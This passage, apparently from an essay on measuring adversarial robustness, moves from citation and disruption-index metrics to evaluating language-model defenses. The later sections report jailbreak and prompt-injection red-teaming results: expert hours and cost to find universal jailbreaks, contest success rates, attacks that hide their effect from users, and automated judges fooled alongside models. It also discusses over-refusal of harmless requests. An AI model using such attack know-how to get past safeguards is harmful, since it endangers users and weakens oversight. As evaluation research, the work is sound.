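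FAR AI concluded that people should be selective about robustness projects. It preferred work on fault-tolerant alignment, its term for making AI training and oversight safe even when some of the models involved can be fooled. One example is using several independent checks, so that if an attacker fools one, another may still catch the attack. FAR AI considered fault-tolerant alignment highly neglected and plausibly tractable.

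It judged progress by accuracy rather than by attention, and its judgment about attention did not depend on an exact paper count. One of the best certified methods could guarantee correct answers for only 54.6% of ImageNet photographs when the permitted changes were too small for people to see. AlexNet, an early neural network, had reached 62% on unaltered photographs in 2012.

FAR AI also suggested comparing the trends in robust and ordinary accuracy, which does not require counting papers. On CIFAR-10, the first record model was 43.1 points less accurate under attack than without one. The gap was less than half as large, at 20.0 points, for the 2024 record model, although that model used far more data and computing power.

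Whether a subject is neglected also depends on whose attention matters. FAR AI noted that researchers concerned with existential risk had paid comparatively little attention to robustness, so some topics important to them, such as attacks with no fixed limit on how the input may change, might still be neglected. A field can have many papers in total but few on the topic a funder cares about.

FAR AI considered tractability low but still gave a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never happen. These estimates are subjective and use a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers have no practical way to cause a catastrophe.

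### Weighting papers by survival

A better count would give a defense paper less credit if its claims fail under independent attack. One version adds up the share of claimed robustness that each defense keeps:

$$W = \sum_i \min\!\left(1,\, \frac{r_i}{c_i}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the robust accuracy that paper $i$ claimed and $r_i$ is the accuracy that remained after the attack. Six defenses in the ICLR 2018 audit have comparable figures. They contribute 1, 0.94, 0.38, 0.20, 0 and 0, so the six papers count as about 2.5.

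The weights are only as reliable as the attacks used to set them, and most papers have no weight because nobody independent has tested them. Counting untested papers as failures would be unfair, but counting them as successes would defeat the purpose of weighting. The total for the whole field will remain highly uncertain until someone audits a random sample.

Researchers can also raise their scores on this version by claiming less. Cascade adversarial training scores 0.94 because it claimed 16% accuracy and kept 15%, at half the usual budget. Thermometer encoding scores only 0.38, although the variant with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy at the full budget.

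Crediting only improvements on the best earlier result would remove that advantage. But nearly every paper would then score zero, and the measure would add little to the list of record results.

### Independent tests and working code

The share of defense papers with an adaptive test is easier to calculate, because a reader can usually find the test in the paper, but it is also easy to inflate. Nearly all researchers were running adaptive tests by 2020, yet Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they chose. A count based on wording would also have included the Sabre paper, which used "adaptive attack" to mean something weaker.

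Counting only tests by outsiders is safer. RobustBench includes models from at most about 7% of defense papers, although separate audits cover some of the rest. Authors could still game the measure by arranging a weak outside test, so each entry should record who attacked the defense, for how long, and whether they designed the attack for that defense.

Researchers can measure the share of papers with working code without attacks, by downloading each program and trying to reproduce its main result. Carlini and colleagues found that the share was 22%. Comparing that share between years would be misleading, because software stops working as it ages. Older papers would do worse even if their authors had been just as careful. A fair comparison would test every paper at the same age, such as one year after publication.

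Authors can easily release code that runs but tests their defense badly, as happened with Sabre, so working code does not prove a claim. The measure is most useful for showing how much of a literature outsiders could check.

### Tracing what the 2024 record used

Another approach is to take a good result and trace the methods behind it. The table does this for Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 record model, which scored 73.71%. The last column shows what each method achieved in an earlier comparison.

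| Part of the 2024 model | Where it came from | Earlier evidence of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Training on multi-step attacks | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | First record of 44.04%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network |
| TRADES training loss | Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019 | 9.0 points on the same network |
| Synthetic training images | Image generation research, adapted by robustness researchers | 3.2 points from a better generator alone |
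| WideResNet design | Ordinary image classification | 1.4 points from a larger version without extra images |

The gains come from different experiments, so adding them up would not give 73.71%, but they show which borrowed parts made a large difference. Bartoldson and colleagues' own contributions were mainly greater scale and a better division of computing power between network size and images.

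Two of the four parts came from outside adversarial machine learning. A count of papers on adversarial examples leaves out research on image generators, even though better generators helped raise the record.

Other papers influenced the result without contributing a component to it. Schmidt and colleagues gave a reason to expect that extra data would help. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack let researchers compare methods fairly, and earlier audits had steered them away from defenses that only disrupted gradients. Perhaps ten of the field's more than 9,000 papers had a clear connection to the record. But each of those ten drew on other work, so the number depends on how far back we trace their influences.

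One measure could credit a paper each time a later record-setting model uses its method, with more credit if removing the method lowers the model's score a lot. TRADES would score very well. This measure would require descriptions of the models and experiments that remove one part at a time. A citation database would not be enough, because it does not distinguish methods researchers used from those they only mentioned.

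This measure would be hard to game, because a researcher would have to set a record or persuade a record-setter to use the method. But it is slow, since a paper from 2025 has had little chance to contribute to a record. With only nine records, one team's preferences can change the ranking. Reuse can reflect habit as well as quality.

### Citation concentration

A simple measure of how concentrated citations are is the share that goes to the most-cited 1% of papers. Calculating it requires only a list of papers and a database of which papers cite which. Chu and Evans found that this share tends to be higher in larger fields, and argued that crowding could explain it.

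Citation concentration alone cannot show whether a field is stuck. The paper by Mądry and colleagues might be cited often because adversarial training works, because researchers have stopped looking for alternatives, or because reviewers expect to see it cited. Papers that propose defenses are also cited by the papers that break them. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, stress that researchers still have no accepted theory of why scientists cite one paper and not another.

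Groups of authors can inflate their citations by citing one another, although changing the figure for a whole field would take a large effort. A more useful measure would count only citations from papers that build on an earlier defense, and calculate the share that go to defenses known to have survived an audit. Someone would have to read the citing papers, or a reliable program would have to classify them.

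### The disruption index

The disruption index is an attempt to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. Park, Leahey and Funk used it in 2023 to argue that science has become less disruptive, in a study of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, write the formula as

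$$CD_t = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

All three numbers are counts of papers published within $t$ years after the paper under study. $N_F$ is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The result ranges from −1, when every counted paper cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when none cites any of the references.

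The index could easily undervalue the research that mattered most for robustness. Researchers who use TRADES, for example, will often also cite the earlier adversarial training method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 later papers cite TRADES along with at least one of its references, 100 cite it alone, and 5,000 cite only the references. TRADES would score (100 − 900)/6,000, or about −0.13. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper with only three citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references, the third cites at least one, and no other paper cites those references.

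*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) suggests that the index mainly shows whether a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, which would fit this example. If so, a method that improves on a famous predecessor will score badly as long as people keep citing both. Larrègue and Gingras cite research which found that most scientific breakthroughs fit the current literature and answer an existing question, and a leaderboard is a good example of such a question.

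Results by country give another reason to doubt the index. Using data from a 2026 study of scientists' ages, Larrègue and Gingras found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive index, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. They suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits, such as citing national references instead of internationally known ones.

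### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no recorded references cannot have any later papers in $N_B$ or $N_R$, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst and colleagues found that this affected Park, Leahey and Funk's evidence for declining disruption. A plotting bug had removed 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the charts but not from the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the analysis too, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

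Most of these scores seem to come from faulty records. In SciSciNet, an open database, 97% of the papers with the maximum score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 had references in the original documents. They concluded that the apparent decline was mostly a result of databases becoming more complete.

Park, Leahey and Funk (*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, 2025) replied that the decline remains after excluding papers without references. Using SciSciNet, the critics' preferred database, they found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about a fifth of the entries they could check in the critics' data were not research. These included letters, book reviews and 456 guides from the *For Dummies* series. Holst and colleagues had looked up 100 papers, of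 which 48 were in Web of Science, the database used in the original study. Web of Science recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics' title had become more cautious. It claimed that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline, according to VUB (2026), the critics' university in Brussels. Some decline probably remains after the corrections, but its size depends heavily on which records a researcher keeps.

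*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) notes that the disruption index has many proposed versions, several of them equally defensible, which may give different results. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that scores cluster so closely around zero that the index often fails to distinguish between papers. Two common variants, one that drops $N_R$ and one that counts only the first five years of citations, made the clustering worse.

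Comparing disruption index scores with expert opinion does not settle which version of the index is best. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics* (2023) warns that experts may be biased against very new ideas and may consider citation counts when they choose important papers. If they do consider citation counts, their choices could agree with the index partly because both rely on citations.

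Authors can also manipulate the index. Citing only a few obscure papers makes later researchers less likely to cite the same references, which raises the score without changing the research.

Park and colleagues mention several studies that found rising disruptiveness in young or fast-changing fields such as AI. A rise in disruptiveness in adversarial machine learning would show that researchers had started to cite different work, perhaps because they had moved from images to jailbreaks. Anyone using the index there would first need to check that the database records the references of preprints, since so much of the literature is on arXiv. They could then compare the scores of defenses that survived independent attacks with those of defenses that failed. If the scores were similar, the index would not help find defenses that work.

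## Choosing robustness measures for language models and deployed systems

Citation data cannot show whether a defense works, so the evidence has to come from attacks. Attacks on image classifiers give a well-defined score. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why nobody has found an equally good score for language models.

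### Why the image test does not carry over

Researchers usually count an attack on a language model as successful if the answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Even people can misjudge whether an answer is harmful, since a non-expert can hardly tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some answers that look harmful should not count, such as when the model repeats a dangerous text that the user typed, because the user has learned nothing new.

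The perturbation budget has no good equivalent for language models. There are some things a language model should never explain, whatever the user types, so any input is a fair attack. Attackers who can download a model's parameters may also retrain it. Nobody would bother to attack an image classifier this way, because anyone can retrain one to give wrong answers. Without an agreed limit, two research groups can easily allow different attacks and get results that are not comparable.

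Because the strongest attacks on language models still often come from human experts, two teams can get quite different results for the same model.

Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, which then labels a harmful answer harmless. Some defenses block whatever a similar judge would call harmful. If the defense and the tester use the same judge, the measured attack success rate will be 0%, however many harmful answers the judge misses.

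Companies also change their models without announcing it, often to block attacks that researchers have just reported. This protects users, but someone who repeats last year's test and gets a better result cannot tell whether the model is more robust or the company has only blocked the attacks in that test.

Some of these problems are less severe for prompt injection. For example, if the attacker wants an assistant to send an email, a program can check whether the assistant sent it. It is harder to build a realistic set of tools, files and accounts for the assistant to use during the test.

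### Reasons for more optimism

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, one of several, that the problems look harder only because researchers have started to work on real ones. Researchers could invent simplified exercises for language models too, such as allowing only a few changes to a sentence, but most have chosen to study attackers without such limits. This is a good explanation of why progress has become harder to measure, but it is not evidence of progress.

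Another view is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a classifier has to label some pictures guacamole and not others, while a language model can be made never to give instructions for explosives. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is still hard to define what the model must never say, or to check that it never says it.

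Companies may also not need a perfectly robust model if several layers of protection make successful attacks rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but they worry that complicated and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They note that other areas of security have suffered serious breaches after companies kept researchers out.

The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may well be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. Both claims can be true, because a model can take much more effort to break than its predecessor even if a determined expert still breaks it every time. Testers can detect this kind of improvement only if they record how much effort an attack took as well as whether it worked.

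### The time and money an attack takes

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the hours of expert work needed to find universal jailbreaks. These jailbreaks work on a wide range of forbidden requests and get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute found one for every system it tested.

The best-known figures compare two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Experts needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from the earlier system and over 7 hours from the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

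Two systems are too few to support that conclusion. The experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public and the 7 hours developing a new attack, so part of the difference in time comes from whether the method was already known. If someone published the second attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it.

Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Xander Davies of the institute reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking the latest models takes from about 30 minutes to about five hours, depending on the company. The institute warns that progress can seem rapid or very limited depending on which systems and subjects people measure.

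It credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. Companies test such classifiers themselves, but these tests can easily overstate success if the judge shares the classifier's blind spots. Attacks by an outside team are a better check if experts also look at some of the answers.

Results from 2026 suggest that several hours of expert work is still enough to break some leading models:

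- **GPT-5.5.** The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.
- **GPT-5.6.** According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's documentation says that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked the ones reported to it. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

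The six hours for GPT-5.5 do not show a decline from the earlier seven, because one test was about cyberattacks and the other was about biology.

FAR AI measures the cost in money instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks that the team tried, but other attacks might still succeed. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the institute's findings, possibly because OpenAI had since fixed the reported weaknesses or because the two teams put in different amounts of effort.

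Money is probably a better unit than hours for comparing different years, because it can include the cost of computing power and of AI systems that help with the attack. Both units can overstate the protection, though, because once one person finds a universal jailbreak, everyone else may be able to use it without spending the time or money needed to find it.

Neither unit measures how much damage a jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a draft rating for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria: how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak gets 0 for added ability if it offers nothing beyond what existing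 tools do, so the same jailbreak could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026 if those tools improve. That is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the rating unsuitable for measuring progress over several years.

### Success rates on fixed attacks and in competitions

The simplest measure for a language model is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Using the same attacks on every model makes the test easy to run and repeat, but the result depends heavily on where the attacks came from.

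*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a robustness score can depend on the choice of attacks. The researchers collected 2,679 prompt injections that had worked on at least one of 13 models, then tried them on all 13 and two others. The success rate was 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus, so a test made only from those attacks would have given Opus a perfect score.

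The same data shows how a fixed test can exaggerate progress. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But some of them had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro, which gave the newer model an advantage. Audits of language model defenses have found even larger gaps between the success rates of old attacks and those of new attacks designed to beat the defense being tested.

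Public competitions avoid stale attacks by paying people to invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks through a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, which made it harder to concentrate on famous models.

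The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and see the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all tries but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions, so counting only submissions would make the models look four times as vulnerable.

Success rates also depend on the participants' skill, since many attempts by beginners lower the rate without making the model any safer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Over 62,000 of the attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The rate in the later contest was almost the same, at 3.2%, but this does not show that robustness was unchanged, because the models, tasks and participants were all different.

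Beginners have less effect on the share of tasks that at least one participant completed. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37. However, this share can only rise as people make more attempts, so organisers should publish the number of attempts on each task.

Prize money is a poor estimate of what an attack costs. The $40,000 works out at less than $5 per successful attack, but many people presumably took part for practice, reputation or fun. A standing bounty that nobody claims is also hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or skilled attackers may have spent their time on something else.

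### How low success rates add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. The table applies the formula to the lowest and highest success rates in the 2026 contest.

| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% per attempt) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% per attempt) |
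|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

After 1,000 attempts, an attacker seems almost certain to succeed against either model, although a single attempt is 17 times as likely to succeed against Gemini as against Opus. The number of attempts needed for an even chance of success shows this difference, at 139 for Opus and 8 for Gemini.

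The contest's results show that the assumptions do not hold exactly. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or an average of 324 for each of the 37 tasks. The formula predicts that this would break about 30 tasks, but participants broke only 13. They did not divide their attempts evenly, which explains some of the shortfall. Some tasks were probably also much harder than others.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can greatly change the chance that repeated attempts succeed. Suppose that half the tasks are impossible and each attempt on the other half has a 1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but 1,000 attempts on a task chosen at random have only a 50% chance of at least one success, compared with 99.3% if every attempt on every task had a 0.5% chance. The risk is still high if the attacker does not mind which task succeeds, since 1,000 attempts on one of the easier tasks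 would almost certainly work.

Results from the 2025 contest fit the formula better. On a test made from the contest's attacks, a single attempt broke the models on 20% to 60% of tasks, and ten attempts broke most models on nearly all tasks. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time.

Attempts can also fail to be independent because attackers learn from their mistakes, which would make later attempts more successful. Dziemian and colleagues saw little sign of this overall, since successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. In real use, a company may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, so limiting the number of attempts is part of the defense.

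Any success rate should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports an early test by the UK institute in which four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases. The researchers ran the same attacks five times in a row, so these figures should not be compared with success rates for single attempts.

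### Refused requests and real incidents

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%, so testers also need to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A better safety score on a refusal test may therefore partly reflect general caution.

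Low rates of refusing harmless requests also matter. In a hypothetical case where one request in 10,000 is harmful and a model refuses 1% of harmless requests, it will refuse about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it receives. Benchmarks cannot measure how often models refuse harmless requests in practice, because the harmless questions in benchmarks usually sound dangerous, and ordinary users may rarely ask anything similar.

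Incidents in real use come closest to the outcome people care about. A useful rate would divide confirmed incidents by the amount of use, since a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one that is equally vulnerable. But the rate would still depend on how many attackers were interested in the model, and many incidents would go unnoticed. In 34 of the 41 tasks that Dziemian and colleagues designed, an attack counted as successful only if, among other conditions, the model's final answer hid the attack from the user. People managed this thousands of times, and the victims of such attacks would not know to report them.

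The table compares the candidate measures. A dash means that no standard figure exists.

| Measure | What testers hold fixed | What they record | Recent figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on a fixed set | The attacks | Share that work | 2.5% to 53% (Dziemian and colleagues) | Attacks become outdated or favour some models |
| Expert time | Subject and standard of success | Hours to a universal jailbreak | 10 minutes and over 7 hours (UK AI Security Institute); 6 hours for GPT-5.5 (The Decoder) | Depends on the team; few tests |
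| Attacker's cost | Testing conditions | Money needed for a reliable jailbreak | Under $300 for two of four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) | Others may reuse the attack for free |
| Public competition | Tasks and rules | Success per attempt and tasks broken | 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt (Dziemian and colleagues) | Depends on who takes part |
| Refusal of harmless requests | The requests | Share refused | – | Requests may not resemble real use |
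| Incidents in use | Definition of an incident | Confirmed cases per amount of use | – | Hidden attacks go unreported |

### Whether a safety test only measures capability

A safety score can rise just because models have become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check for this. The title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety.

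They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put all the tests on the same scale and then combined them into one capability score for each model:

$$c_i=\sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the adjusted score of model $i$ on test $j$. Principal component analysis sets the weights $w_j$ so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation.

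Ren and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on a safety test. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They call a correlation below 0.4 low. For comparison, the general capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety tests they examined were closely related to capability.

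For vision models, they used ordinary accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score. The results for robustness tests were sharply divided:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| *Language models* | |
| ANLI: reasoning questions that fooled older models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: questions with typos, changed words and other alterations | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++: similar, with stronger attacks | 0.46 |
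| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model | −0.43 |
| Jailbreaks found by a gradient-based search | −0.28 |
| *Vision models* | |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 0.98 |
| Small pixel changes found by a many-step attack | −0.42 |

The tests with high correlations mostly measure how good a model is at its ordinary task. The unaltered questions behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ already had a correlation of 0.62, so altering them did little to make the tests measure something else. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may once have measured a separate weakness that more capable models no longer have.

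Better general ability does not seem to make models more resistant to jailbreaks or small pixel changes. This supports using robust accuracy to measure something distinct from ordinary accuracy. The two can still improve together, as they have over time in the record models on CIFAR-10. The negative figure for pixel changes comes from a comparison of 63 models trained to resist attacks.

As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation does not make a test good. A test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation suggests that the problem may shrink as models become more capable, even if it is important. In that case, safety researchers might do more good working on other problems.

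The jailbreak figures are also imprecise. With only 26 models, the correlations of −0.31 and −0.28 could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues later found a trend the other way, with more capable models slightly harder to attack, but it was not statistically significant across 13 models. The UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

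Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give a stronger reason for caution about small samples. In their first nine models, one safety score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with 20 models. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, that disappeared with 18. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

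Whether a benchmark passes the capability check can also depend on how testers calculate the score. In R-Judge, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues studied, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each is unsafe. The usual score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

F1 has another flaw. It combines precision, the share of "unsafe" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, which is 0.527. Its score is therefore

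$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.527\times 1}{0.527+1}=0.690$$

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than this, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues found some agreement between separate safety tests. Models that refused or failed to carry out harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, also tended to resist a different set of jailbreaks. The correlation was 0.72 after they adjusted for general knowledge, with a wide plausible range of 0.17 to 0.97.

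Desai and colleagues confirmed part of the original finding with a larger set of tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with other tests of the same subject. Two tests were also more likely to give similar rankings if both used a language model as a judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing. Agreement between several jailbreak tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on automated judges.

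### Measures to report together

No single measure can replace robust accuracy, but a small set can cover most of the weaknesses:

1. **Expert hours and total cost of a universal jailbreak, for each subject.** If the experts fail, the report should state how much they spent before stopping. Because they can invent new attacks, this guards against high scores on outdated ones.
2. **Success rate on a fixed set of attacks.** It is repeatable, so it helps show whether a change in expert hours comes from the model or from a different team. Testers should add new attacks every year, run them on at least one old model as well, and publish the set's correlation with capability over as many models as possible.
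3. **Share of tasks broken in a public competition, with the number of attempts on each.** Hundreds of participants may find weaknesses that a small team of experts would miss.
4. **Share of harmless requests refused.** Testers should measure this on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards switched on. It exposes models that resist attacks only by refusing too much.
5. **Confirmed incidents per million conversations or tasks.** This shows whether attacks that work in tests also cause harm in practice. The other tests, in turn, help show whether a low number of incidents means good protection or poor detection.

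Changes in these figures are easiest to interpret together. If experts need more time to find a successful attack and the model refuses harmless requests as often as before, the safeguards have probably improved. If those refusals also rise, the model may only have become more cautious. If old attacks succeed less often but experts need no more time to find new ones, the company has probably only blocked known attacks.
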